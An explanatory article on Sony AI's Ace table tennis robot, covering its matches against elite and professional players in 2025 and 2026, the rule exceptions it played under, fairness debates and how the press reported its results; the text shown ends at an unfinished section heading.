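# Sony AI's Ace robot against elite and professional table tennis players: the matches of 2025 and 2026

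## The robot, its opponents and the three series of matches

Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research division, began developing the table tennis robot Ace in 2020. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Ace played three series of matches against highly trained players. The last opponent was Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. On 22 April 2026, the journal *Nature* published the Sony AI team's study of the first series. In a press release that day, Sony AI (2026) called Ace the first robot to reach expert human level in a commonly played competitive sport in the physical world.

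Ace is an arm with a racket at its end and eight joints, two of which slide and six of which rotate, according to Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. The sliding joints move the whole arm, and a small cup holds the ball for serves because the robot has no second hand. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three further camera units measure its spin. A neural network turns these measurements into movement. It learned its rally strokes entirely in computer simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. The team then ran the trained network on the real robot without further training, according to Sony AI's company feature *Inside Project Ace* (2026).

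O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, reports that Sony built an Olympic-sized court at its Tokyo headquarters and tried to keep the robot's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that it would be easy to make a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and shot it out faster than anyone could return it. A win by such a machine would show little about skill or tactics.

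### Scoring and spin

A player wins a point when the opponent fails to make a legal return. The first player to reach 11 points wins the game. At 10–10, international rules require a two-point lead to win, but games against Ace could end 11–10. A match is played over an odd number of games, commonly five or seven in competition, and the player who wins the majority wins the match. The serve passes to the other player every two points.

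Ace won a game against a professional player in April 2025, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the journal's press summary of the study. It first won a match against a professional in December 2025. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), a blog post of 10 June, mixes up games and matches, as accounts of Ace sometimes do, and gives December as the date Ace won its "first game against a professional player".

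Players put spin on the ball by brushing it with the rubber of the racket. Topspin, in which the top of the ball turns in the direction of flight, makes the ball dip and then kick forward off the table. Backspin holds the ball up and slows it at the bounce. Spin also changes how the ball leaves the receiver's racket. If the receiver holds the racket at the same angle for both, heavy topspin sends the ball up and off the far end of the table, and heavy backspin sends it down into the net. A player who misreads the spin can therefore reach the ball in time and still lose the point.

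A table tennis ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times per second, according to the project website. At 20 metres per second, it covers the 2.74-metre length of the table in about 0.14 seconds. Sony AI puts the response time of an elite human player at roughly 0.23 seconds, so against the fastest shots a player has to start moving based on cues from the opponent's stroke.

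### Elite and professional players

The study divided the robot's opponents into elite and professional players. Elite players had more than ten years of active experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average, but did not play professionally. According to a summary from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026), they had also all appeared in national tournaments. Professional players were active in a recognised professional league, and the two in the study played in Japan's.

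League membership is a broad criterion. The best career world rankings that Sony AI lists for the eight professionals who played Ace in 2026 range from 5th, for Hirano, to 296th. Men and women are ranked separately, and three of the eight had no current ranking in April 2026. A win over one professional can therefore be much more significant than a win over another.

### The three series

The *Nature* study covers only the first series, which took place in April 2025, a year before publication. The opponents were five elite players (Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi) and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. Ace lost to both professionals.

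The team kept working on the robot after submitting its manuscript. In a second series, in December 2025, Ace played the professionals Mayuka Taira and Kazuhiro Yoshimura and beat Taira. The press release lists four new opponents for December, these two professionals and two elite players. The project website also lists Saeki and Rui Takenaka, two elite players who already knew the robot, in the December tournament, so the press release does not seem to cover every participant.

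The third series ran from 17 February to 21 April 2026. Ace faced eight opponents, all professionals, and met one of them, Shiomi, twice. The first five of the nine meetings were what Sony AI calls internal assessments, which followed competition rules but had no outside umpires. Outside umpires judged the last four, three on 25 March and the one with Hirano on 21 April.

| Series | Opponents | Where the results appeared |
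|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players, two professionals | Peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, 22 April 2026 |
| December 2025 | Two professionals, two new elite players and at least two returning ones | Press release by Sony AI, 22 April 2026, and the project website |
| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals | Blog post by Sony AI, 10 June 2026; the April press release had already mentioned three of the March opponents |

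Only the information in the first row was peer reviewed. Sony AI itself reported the scores and conditions for the other two.

The order of events is easy to confuse because the study and the win over Taira became widely known in the same week. Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read* correctly dates the Taira match to December 2025 and mentions the wins of March 2026. It then says that Sony published "the results" in *Nature* in April, which readers could take to include those wins. Sony AI's feature article could cause the same confusion by opening with a rally against Taira and then describing the *Nature* research as introducing a system capable of beating professionals, though Ace beat none in the matches the study reports. A photograph in AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) shows the team, table tennis officials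 and Taira beside the robot, and its caption dates their official match to December 2025.

### Earlier table tennis robots

Engineers have been building table tennis robots since 1983, when John Billingsley, later a professor of mechatronics at the University of Southern Queensland in Australia, proposed a contest between them, with rules simplified to suit the technology of the time. Billingsley, now retired, told O'Brien that he did not want to belittle Ace's achievement, but that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques" and that a person with two eyes would have little chance against cameras all around the court. Sony's care over the robot's speed and reach does not address this objection, which is about what the robot can see.

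Most of the work in between dealt with one part of the game at a time, such as returning a ball, hitting a target, smashing, or keeping up a rally with a cooperative partner. The Vietnamese firm TOSY showed a robot called TOPIO at a Tokyo exhibition in 2007. The Japanese company Omron built Forpheus, which can sustain long rallies with skilled players. It calculates each return from models of the ball's flight and bounce, and is meant to keep the rally going and give the human player feedback. According to Nature Asia, when researchers did test robots against opponents, they often chose beginners or amateurs and often modified the rules and equipment to limit the ball's speed and spin.

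Before Ace, Google DeepMind's robot came closest to playing the full competitive game. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes a commercial six-jointed arm on two rails, one allowing 4 metres of movement from side to side and the other 2 metres towards and away from the table. The robot had 17 separately trained skills, including forehand shots aimed left or right and returns of particular kinds of serve. A second layer of software chose a skill for each incoming ball, based partly on what had worked against that opponent so far.

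To find opponents of known strength, the team had a professional coach play 59 volunteers and rate them as beginner, intermediate, advanced or "advanced+". Twenty-nine of them then played the robot, which had not faced any of them before. It won 13 of the 29 matches, or 45 per cent.

| Opponents' level | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
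| Advanced and advanced+ | 0% | 34% |

D'Ambrosio and colleagues concluded that the robot played like an intermediate amateur, though in a somewhat altered game. The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win or lose a point until the robot had returned the serve. The referee had the point replayed if the robot went into a protective stop, or if the ball rose about two metres above the table and out of the cameras' view. The players completed all three games even when one side had won the first two. The human players also had to use a special racket instead of their own. It carried lights for motion tracking and had short-pimpled rubber rather than the smooth rubber that advanced players tend to use.

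The serving rule probably mattered most. A server chooses the spin, speed and placement without having to deal with an incoming ball, and skilled players win many points from this. The rule took those points away, which helped the robot. It also helped the humans a little, because a failed serve carried no penalty and some of the better players kept trying risky ones. In a smaller study with five other matches, the human and the robot's side took turns to serve, and points counted on the human's serves. The robot won one of the five matches, against the beginner, and 117 of 271 points. The team judged the robot's ability to return serves to be at about beginner level.

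The earlier robot's main weakness was backspin. Balls with heavy backspin stay low, and the software kept the racket from coming too close to the table to protect it from damage. The robot returned about half of the balls with some backspin and almost none with more. It coped better with topspin, returning 60 per cent of balls at an estimated 80 radians per second, or about 13 turns per second. Sony AI reports that Ace returned more than 75 per cent of balls across spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. The two teams measured spin differently and tested against different players, but the gap is far too large to be explained by those differences. Peter Dürr, who leads the Ace project, attributes the difference from earlier systems largely to hardware. He says they paired good cameras with off-the-shelf robots, whereas Sony designed its own arm and used specialised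 sensors.

DeepMind's robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate opponent, but did worse in the second. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspected that people needed a game to get used to the robot and the unfamiliar racket, and that the more skilled players then found the robot's weak points. Ace's opponents in 2026 were also all playing it for the first time, so a similar effect may have influenced those results.

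### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Legged robots are a separate line of work and, on the evidence so far, play at a much lower level than Ace. *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente* (Alvy, September 2025) describes HITTER, a humanoid that had exchanged 106 consecutive shots with a person, and compares its play to a decent beginner's.

Table tennis became an official event at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* that twelve teams entered, all with the same full-size robot, so the contest depended mainly on software. The robots played without remote control or preset movements. A joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final. The robots played only other robots,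 so the results don't directly measure their strength against people.

A humanoid also has to stay upright while it plays, unlike an arm on a sliding base. Balls that land just over the net are among the hardest for it, because it may hit the table or fall if it stretches too far. Like Ace, it relies on cameras around the court. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), ten motion-capture cameras supplied the robots' view of the game in Beijing. At the opening ceremony on 22 August, another humanoid, AgiBot's Expedition A3, traded shots with Ding in an exhibition rather than a match.

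Robots have begun playing full games against people at a modest level. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid play complete 11-point games against a recreational player. Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) reported that two robots kept a rally going for 142 shots at a trade fair in Shanghai in November 2026. Ace's developers also started with cooperative rallies before moving on to opponents who were trying to win.

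## The rules, and where the matches departed from ordinary play

When Sony AI announced the *Nature* study in April 2026, it said that Ace had played under International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF) regulations, and JST says the same. Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026), the journal's press summary, says instead that the matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* says they were standard Japanese competitive rules and that the robot did not need special treatment. Sony AI said only that the 2026 matches used "official competition rules".

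These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a match under the rules of the T.League, Japan's professional league, is mostly a match under international rules. According to Tリーグ's *規約・規程集* (2021), the league's collected rules, its competition rules cover only the points on which it differs from the ITTF and the Japanese Table Tennis Association (JTTA). The JTTA's rulebook governs the rest.

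Sony engineers Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that Ace complies with ITTF rules except for safety-related changes, such as bans on entering the opponent's side of the court and on changing ends. However, safety cannot explain how games were decided at 10–10, and the robot's serve also relies on an exception in the rules.

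### The deciding point at 10–10

International rules require a two-point lead from 10–10, and NBC Olympics explains that this also applies at the Olympic Games. Article 5 of the T.League's competition rules drops this requirement in most games, so a player can win 11–10. This edition of the rules dates from September 2021, but the league seems to have kept the rule. *Hayata Hina suffered another defeat!*, on the website of equipment maker Sanwei Sport, reports that Hina Hayata lost three league games in a row by 10–11 on 5 January, apparently in 2025. Ultimate Table Tennis, India's professional league, also decides games at 10–10 with a single "golden point".

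Four of the 53 games in Sony AI's results for 2026 ended 11–10, which confirms that the matches did not require a two-point lead. Ace won two and lost two. It lost one to Shiomi on 26 February, in the second game, after winning the first. It lost the other on 25 March to Igarashi (a male professional, not the Miyuki Igarashi of April 2025), in the third and last game. In both cases Ace was one point from winning the match and lost it. Both of the 11–10 games Ace won were opening games, and it also won the next game each time. The rule therefore gave Ace no obvious benefit in 2026, and may have made it lose a match or two.

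A single deciding point generally helps the weaker side a little, compared with requiring a two-point lead. Suppose the stronger player wins each point with probability *p*, whoever is serving. If she needs a two-point lead from 10–10, the players in effect play pairs of points until one of them wins both points in a pair. Her chance of winning is then *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). For *p* = 0.55, that is about 0.60, compared with 0.55 for a single deciding point.

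Under ITTF rules, the serve changes after every point from 10–10 onwards, so each player serves once before either can win. If a single point decides the game instead, only one player gets to serve. In the usual order, that is whoever served first in the game, which is an advantage for a player with a strong serve.

Sony AI did not adopt the league's rules in full either. In the T.League, the last possible game of a match starts at 6–6 and requires a two-point lead. The league also requires a two-point lead in every playoff game. But Ace beat Shiomi 11–0 in one third game and Kihara 11–5 in another, and neither score is possible from a 6–6 start. Igarashi won a third game 11–10, without a two-point lead. The 2026 matches thus applied the league's rules for ordinary games to the last game too. Playing the last game in full probably favours the stronger side, because from 6–6 a player needs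 only five points to win.

Ace's 2026 matches were also short, at the best of three games, whereas T.League singles are the best of five and Olympic singles the best of seven. The international rules allow any odd number of games, but a shorter match gives the weaker player a better chance. If each game is independent of the last, a player who wins 40 per cent of games will win about 35 per cent of best-of-three matches, 32 per cent of best-of-five and 29 per cent of best-of-seven. A short match also leaves a player less time to work out an unfamiliar opponent. Sony AI partly made up for this by having each opponent play two to four matches on the same day.

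### Changing ends and entering the robot's side

Players normally swap ends after each game and once more during the last possible game, so that neither keeps the better end. Judging by the arena standards in the T.League rulebook, light and air conditioning can make one end better. The standards require even lighting of at least 1,000 lux over the table in the regular season, shade from daylight, and air conditioning that staff can easily switch on and off during a match.

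Ace stayed at the same end throughout. Its arm is mounted on a sliding stage, so changing ends would have meant moving the machine or building a second one. On a purpose-built indoor court, the two ends probably differed little in light or air movement, and any difference could have favoured either side. The arrangement was convenient for Ace's engineers, who had to get the arm and cameras working for only one position.

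The ban on entering the opponent's side affects a rare shot. A ball with heavy backspin can land on the receiver's half of the table and then bounce back over the net. In ordinary play, the receiver may run around the table to hit it before it lands again. Human players were not allowed to do this against Ace. The ban took a legal option away only from them, because Mukai and colleagues designed the robot's reach to cover its own half of the table. The ban was clearly for safety, since the centre of Ace's racket reached 22 metres per second in tests.

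### The one-handed serve

In an ordinary serve, the player rests the ball on the open palm of the free hand, throws it up at least 16 centimetres and hits it as it falls. Ace has only one arm. Mukai and colleagues cite an exception in the ITTF rules that lets the referee permit a one-handed serve for players who cannot use both hands because of a physical disability, and conclude that a one-handed mechanism was appropriate for the robot.

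A separate feeder supplies the ball to the cup on the racket holder. The arm tosses the ball out of the cup, then swings the racket to strike it as it falls. The feeder saves the robot from picking up balls and keeps play moving. This is close to T.League practice, since the league uses several match balls rather than one.

The exception exists for people, and applying it to a machine is a matter of judgement. Serving was still difficult for Ace, because the same arm had to toss the ball and then swing in the time the ball took to rise and fall. But the arrangement may also have made the serve harder to receive. A receiver normally watches the toss and the swing as separate movements to judge when the ball will come and with what spin. Ace made both with one arm, which most of its opponents had never seen before. Service winners were one of the robot's strengths in April 2025, so this was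 probably the most valuable of the departures to Ace. The match results are not enough to determine how much of that strength came from the unfamiliar motion and how much from the speed and spin of the serves.

Ace's matches still departed far less from ordinary play than those of Google DeepMind's robot, which could not serve at all. Ace's racket holder also takes any standard racket approved by the ITTF. SlashGear is right that Sony AI altered the game much less than earlier researchers had, but Ace still received special treatment because its serve needs a referee's exception.

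### The court and the umpires

Peter Dürr, the project's leader, told O'Brien that the court Sony built at its Tokyo headquarters was meant to give the players a "level playing field". Sony AI also develops the robot in Zurich, in a laboratory too small to meet ITTF regulations. The engineers there replaced one of the arm's two sliding axes with a rotating one so that the robot would fit. According to Mukai and colleagues, the matches against professionals used the version with two sliding axes because the Tokyo office had more room.

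Ace therefore had an unusual home advantage. A visiting professional has to get used to the bounce of a new table, the lighting and the floor. Ace had learned to play in a simulation, and Sony AI had used data from earlier competitive matches to refine its models of the ball's flight and contact with the table and racket. Professionals regularly adapt to new venues, so the effect may have been small, but it can only have favoured the robot.

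O'Brien reports that two JTTA umpires judged the games in the *Nature* study, and SlashGear says two umpired each match. For 2026, Sony AI names four JTTA-licensed umpires, Yuko Sakagishi, Michiko Yamaguchi, Miho Seki and Sachiko Maeda, and thanks them for ensuring that "each point was scored fairly". They were not present at the internal assessments in February and March.

The umpire decides whether a serve was legal and whether it touched the net on its way over. The umpire also decides whether a ball hit the top edge of the table, which counts as good, or the side, which does not. Sony AI reports that Ace was placing its shots closer to the edge by the later matches, so edge calls may have become more frequent. In the internal assessments, the players and Sony AI's staff presumably made such calls.

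Most of those assessments were too one-sided for a few wrong calls to have changed the result. The exceptions are the two against Shiomi, each of which included an 11–10 game. Ace won one and lost the other, and a single disputed point could have reversed either result.

### Who recruited the players, and who had met Ace before

The Japanese table tennis equipment maker Victas is the project's official athletic partner. Sony AI credits it with recruiting players, collecting and analysing data, giving strategic advice and setting up the experimental environment. Victas has contacts among professional players, whom a research group would find hard to recruit alone. But its role also means that the choice of opponents, the court setup and the analysis of play were not fully independent of the project. Of the people running the matches, the JTTA umpires were the most clearly independent.

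The opponents did not come through a draw or qualifying event. The professionals of 2026 volunteered their time, according to Sony AI, and had no league points or world ranking at stake. Players who volunteer may be more curious about the robot than their colleagues, or have more free time between tournaments. Neither would make them weaker players, but they are not a random sample, so Ace's win rate against them cannot be taken as its win rate against professionals in general.

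Many opponents had not played against the robot before, according to Sony AI's project website for the 2025 players and its June 2026 post for the rest.

| Series | Playing Ace for the first time | Had played Ace before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Riki Abe, Miyu Sasaki, Miyuki Igarashi, Minami Ando, Kakeru Sone | Mizuki Akagawa |
| December 2025 | Mayuka Taira, Kazuhiro Yoshimura, Honoka Nozaki, Haruki Maehara | Akito Saeki, Rui Takenaka |
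| February to April 2026 | All eight professionals | Shiomi, at the second of her two meetings |

Saeki also played in April 2025, but it is unclear whether he had faced Ace before. Yamato Kawamata, a table tennis coach, has played against the robot since late 2023.

All ten professionals who played Ace in December 2025 and 2026 were facing it for the first time. The two who beat it in April 2025 were too, so unfamiliarity alone did not decide a match. Ace was better prepared for its opponents, however. The team started its simulated training from moments in recorded human play, and for the 2026 matches added shots from the April 2025 matches and from internal assessments against professionals. As far as Sony AI's accounts show, Ace had no data on Kihara or Hirano as individuals, but it had practised extensively against shots like theirs, while they had no practice against anything like Ace.

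A rematch can test how much this mattered, and Shiomi was the only professional in 2026 to have one. Ace won three of its four matches against her on 26 February and both on 18 March. She did not do better the second time, but she had little chance to adapt in three weeks with no known practice against the robot. Six short matches with one player can't settle the question, especially since the human opponents of DeepMind's robot did improve after a single game.

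### Cameras, body language and fairness

A match can follow the rules of table tennis and still be an unequal test, because the rules were written for human players and do not limit how a player may see the ball. Ace uses cameras around the court, which also measure the ball's spin directly, partly by following the logo printed on it. A human has to infer spin from the opponent's stroke and the ball's flight. Skilled servers exploit this by making different serves look alike, but the disguise largely fails against a robot that measures spin directly.

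Opponents can read less from the robot's body than from a human's, because it has no face, eyes or shoulders to watch. Its symmetrical arm has no separate forehand and backhand, so opponents cannot look for the weaker one. Hirano said after her matches that she could not play mind games with it as she would with a person.

The robotics pioneer John Billingsley objected to the cameras in an email to the Associated Press, which O'Brien quotes in the original report. He wrote that Sony's team had "gone at the task mob-handed", a British expression for turning up with a large gang. He was complaining about the amount of equipment used, which he thought left a two-eyed player little chance. He still saw value in the exercise because he thought real progress came from contests, in ball games as much as in space travel.

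O'Brien's article also contains the nearest thing to an answer, although Sony AI's researchers were discussing fairness in general, not replying to Billingsley. Michael Spranger ruled out a machine that won on speed alone and said that "it has to win by actually playing the game", through decisions, tactics and, to some extent, skill.

Ace's hardware was designed around the movements of skilled human players. Mukai and colleagues set the size of the robot's playing area by recording the racket movements of two advanced players with university league experience. They also timed two players from a Japanese professional league, who hit the ball once every 1.01 seconds on average in match rallies and every 0.67 seconds at the fastest. They designed Ace to complete a full swing every 0.8 seconds, with a racket speed of 20 metres per second to match an elite player's smash. The finished robot slightly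 exceeded that speed in tests. Its fastest shot in the April 2025 matches travelled at 16.4 metres per second, according to JST, which was slower than some of the human shots it returned, the fastest of which reached 19.6.

Sony AI does not claim that the robot's senses are equal to a person's. It describes the cameras on its project website under the heading "Superhuman Perception", and Dürr said in the press release that the robot matched or exceeded human reaction time. The disagreement with Billingsley is therefore mostly about what counts as the achievement. Sony AI wanted to show that a machine can sense and react quickly enough to beat skilled people at a physical sport, and for that purpose better sensors are part of the result. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can outplay people when both have the same information will see the better sensors as a confounding factor.

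Ace may also lack information that its opponents have. Sony AI's press release describes sensors for the ball's position and spin but mentions none for the opponent's body. If Ace does not use the opponent's stance and backswing, it misses cues that human players rely on, though it also cannot be fooled by a feint. However, Mukai and colleagues write in general terms of controllers that use information about "the ball and the opponent", so Ace may use some information about the player.

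The results contradict the strongest version of Billingsley's claim. Ando and Sone both beat Ace in April 2025 despite its cameras, and in 2026 Ono won all three of his matches against it. The cameras also can't explain most of the improvement between those two series. Sony AI says it kept much of the perception system the same, apart from slightly faster ball detection, and made larger changes to the robot's training, physics models and motors. The cameras may still have been necessary for the wins. Matches with the spin measurement switched off, or with cameras only at the robot's end of the table, would show how much Ace depends on its cameras.

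## The April 2025 matches reported in the Nature study

In April 2025, Ace played one match each against five elite players and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, on Sony's court in Tokyo, with licensed umpires. It won three of the matches against elite players and lost both against the professionals. According to JST, Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals.

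The five elite players were Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi. Accounts of their standing differ slightly. SlashGear says they had played in "regional or national" championships, a lower bar than the national tournaments that JST mentions. Sony AI's feature article calls them "elite university" players, and some news outlets call them amateurs. In the study, "elite" means the level just below professional, but many readers would take it to include the best players in the world.

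Neither Sony AI's public accounts nor the journal's press summary specifies which three elite players lost, which professional lost a game, or how many points each side scored. The totals are enough to work out the score of each match in games, but not which player each score belongs to.

### Working out the match scores

Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players, but only seven games in total. Winning three best-of-five matches would have required at least nine game wins, three in each. If all five matches had the same format, they must have been best of three.

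Ace must have won one match 2–0 and two 2–1, and lost one 1–2 and one 0–2. Its three match wins account for six of the seven games it won, so the seventh came in a match it lost. The elite players won six games, four of them in the two matches they won. Their other two games came in separate matches, because the loser of a best-of-three match can win at most one game.

Ace lost both of its matches against professionals, winning one game and losing six. Kyodo News' *AI robot beats elite table tennis players* gives the format as best of five, and the totals fit no other common format. Two best-of-three matches can last at most six games, and losing two best-of-seven matches takes at least eight. Ace therefore lost one match 0–3 and the other 1–3.

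| Opponents | Format | Matches won | Games won | Ace's match scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | Best of three | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 | 2–0, 2–1, 2–1, 1–2, 0–2 |
| Two professionals | Best of five | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 | 1–3, 0–3 |

Longer matches favour the stronger player, but Ace would have lost both its matches against professionals even in the best-of-three format that Sony AI used in 2026. In the match that ended 1–3, Ace won only one of the first three games, so it would have lost a best-of-three match 1–2, or 0–2 if its win came in the third game.

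The elite matches were much closer. Three of the five went to a deciding third game, and Ace won two of those three. It could have won anywhere from one to four of the five matches, depending on how those deciding games went.

### How much five matches can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying win rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. If a player wins a share *p* of *n* matches, the interval is

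(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For three wins in five matches, *p* is 0.6 and *n* is 5, which gives 0.557 ± 0.326. The interval runs from about 23 per cent to 88 per cent.

The result is therefore consistent with Ace losing more than three-quarters of its matches against players like these, or with it winning seven in eight. A robot exactly as good as its opponents would win at least three matches out of five half the time. Over five matches, only a 5–0 result would have put the whole interval above 50 per cent, with a lower end of about 57 per cent. At a steady 60 per cent win rate, Ace would have needed almost 100 matches to put the whole interval above 50 per cent.

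Counting games instead of matches gives a slightly narrower interval of 29 to 77 per cent, based on seven wins in 13 games. But this interval understates the uncertainty, because games in the same match are not independent. A player whose style works well against the robot in the first game will probably have the same advantage in the second.

If Ace's 54 per cent share of games were its true chance of winning each one, it would have about a 56 per cent chance of winning a best-of-three match. The game totals therefore suggest a slightly smaller advantage than its three wins in five matches do, and neither figure is far from even.

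There is even less evidence on the professionals. Ace won neither of its two matches against them, which gives an interval of 0 to 66 per cent for its win rate, and one of the seven games, which gives an interval of 3 to 51 per cent. The games make it unlikely that Ace was clearly better than Ando and Sone, but they are too few to show how far behind it was.

The matches don't prove that the professionals were harder opponents than the elite players. Ace lost four of its seven matches, including both against professionals. If the four defeats had been spread at random among the opponents, both professionals would have beaten Ace 29 per cent of the time. It is still reasonable to think that the professionals were stronger, mainly because they play in a professional league.

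These calculations allow only for chance. They treat the five elite players as a random sample of players at their level, which they were not, because Sony's partner Victas recruited them. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of the robot's performance, said in Sony AI's feature article that every player has a different style and that new opponents reveal flaws the team had not seen. He also said that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can affect a result. With only one match per opponent, we cannot separate a player's strength from how well they played that day.

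The study's measurements of individual shots, such as how often Ace returned balls with different amounts of spin, draw on a larger sample than the match results. A game lasts at least 11 points, so the 20 games contained at least 220 points. But the shots came from only seven opponents, so they may not represent the full range of styles Ace would meet elsewhere.

### "Outplaying" and "expert-level"

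The study is titled *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, but *Nature* used more cautious words elsewhere. According to Nature Asia, the headlines of the journal's podcast and an accompanying commentary describe a robot that "can beat elite players". In *Meet Ace*, Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor in chief, called Ace "quite likely" the first autonomous system in the real world "competitive with" elite players.

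Ace's three wins in five matches show that it can beat elite players. Skipper's wording is also well supported, since Ace and the elite players finished only one game apart. "Outplaying" is harder to justify because it suggests that Ace was the better side. Ace did finish ahead, but only by one match and one game, and five matches are too few to show that it was better than elite players in general.

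According to the Nature article, as quoted by Kyodo News, the results demonstrate that "it is possible for AI systems to outperform human athletes" in interactive games of physical skill. The phrase "to our knowledge" qualifies the claim that this was the first such demonstration. The claim about what is possible holds up as long as "human athletes" means some athletes and not the best ones.

In its press release, Sony AI went further and said that Ace had achieved "human, expert-level play". That is fair if players with the elite group's experience and training count as experts, as they do by most ordinary standards, because Ace was competitive with them. If only professionals count, Ace had not reached expert level in April 2025.

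Sony AI's comparisons encourage the stronger reading. Its feature article places Ace among AI milestones such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in 1997, whereas Ace's wins in April 2025 were over players who did not compete professionally. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, acknowledges in the same article that "some people are still better than this system", and the article makes clear that Ace had not reached the level of world champions.

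The claim to be first is better supported. Sony AI says that no earlier robot had surpassed an amateur level in competitive play. Google DeepMind's robot, the closest predecessor, lost all its matches against advanced players and did not serve. Ace served, faced full-speed shots with heavy spin, and won most of its matches against players who train seriously. However, the elite players Ace beat were not professionals either, so the strength of their opponents distinguishes the two robots better than the opponents' amateur or professional status.

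Sony AI's statements about professionals are less careful. In its press release, the company calls Ace "competitive with elite and professional-level" players, reports the three wins over elite players, and then refers to "competitive performances in the remaining matches". Ace lost all four of those matches, two to elite players and two to professionals, and won two of the 12 games. Some of the ten games it lost may have been close, but there is no way to tell without point scores. Sony AI never says directly in the press release that Ace lost to both professionals in the study.

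By June 2026, Sony AI had several wins over professionals to report and was more frank about the April 2025 matches, writing, "We were unable to outplay professional players." That description is fair, and including it in the April press release would have made the release much clearer.

### How the press reported the results

Many reports had the results right. Dunham, writing for Reuters, reported that Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, and cited Sony AI separately for the later wins. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* also distinguished these matches from the later ones and stated that Ando and Sone both beat Ace. Semafor reported the results correctly in two sentences, describing the elite players as "top amateurs".

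The most consequential mistake was to report that Ace won one match out of seven, when it won one game out of seven. Bezmalinović writes in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* that Ace "won one out of seven matches against professional players". AI Directory gives the same figure in a short summary that credits Wired. The mistake adds a victory over a professional that did not happen in April 2025, and it turns two matches into seven. Readers would have little reason to doubt the figure, because Ace could easily have played seven matches against two opponents.

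Translation may explain the error in Bezmalinović's version, which first appeared in German. German speakers usually call a game of table tennis a *Satz* ("set"), while *Spiel*, the literal translation of "game", can mean a whole match. Translation would not explain the same error in AI Directory's English summary, but English speakers also use "game" loosely for a whole contest.

Other reports made the opposite mistake and called matches games. The Independent's *Robot beats elite table tennis players at their own game* (2026) describes Ace as "losing two games against professionals", but it lost two matches and six games to them. Tangermann, in *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong*, likewise reports three wins in five "games" against elite players and two lost games against professionals. The error makes little difference to Ace's win rate against the elite players,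 since it won 60 per cent of the matches and 54 per cent of the games, but it makes the defeats by the professionals look much milder than they were.

Tangermann's article also turns a careful statement from the paper into a false one. According to the lines quoted in Kottke.org's *This Ping Pong Robot Can Beat Elite Human Players*, the team evaluated Ace in matches against elite and professional players under official rules, and Ace "achieved several victories". This is true, but the lines don't specify that all the victories came against the elite players. Tangermann, citing the paper, writes that the researchers taught the robot to "repeatedly beat" elite and professional players. The claim about professionals is false, and the same article later reports that Ace lost to them in April 2025.

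Leistner (2026) makes a similar claim in the Euronews article *Meet ACE*, writing that "in a new study" the robot "has beaten professional players". Ace had beaten professionals by the time the article appeared, but not in the study. Leistner does explain later in the article that the December matches took place after the team had submitted its paper.

Ace lost both professional matches in the study. The journal's press summary stated this plainly, but a journalist who relied on Sony AI's project website and press release could have missed it. The website carries the study's title and links to the *Nature* article, and its introduction credits Ace with beating elite players several times and with its first win over a professional. It does not give the date of that win, which came in December 2025, after the matches in the study.

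Some reports left out the result. In an Associated Press article, O'Brien names Ando and Sone among the players who competed against Ace but does not say that they won, and gives no score for any of the April matches. The omission matters because many outlets run Associated Press stories, and both Fortune and The Durango Herald carried this one. O'Brien does accurately write in the opening sentence that the robot was "sometimes defeating" elite players.

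Kyodo News instead understated Ace's ability, describing it as "still unable to defeat professional athletes". That was true of the robot in the study but was four months out of date when the study appeared.

Headlines tended to be more exaggerated than the articles beneath them. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players* correctly reports the two defeats by professionals, but the players Ace beat in the study were a level below professional and hardly among the world's best. GB News' *Table tennis playing robot annihilates elite players with 'impossible move'* also gives the correct results, including Ace's one win in seven games against the professionals, but Ace led the elite players by only seven games to six.

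### What peer review covers

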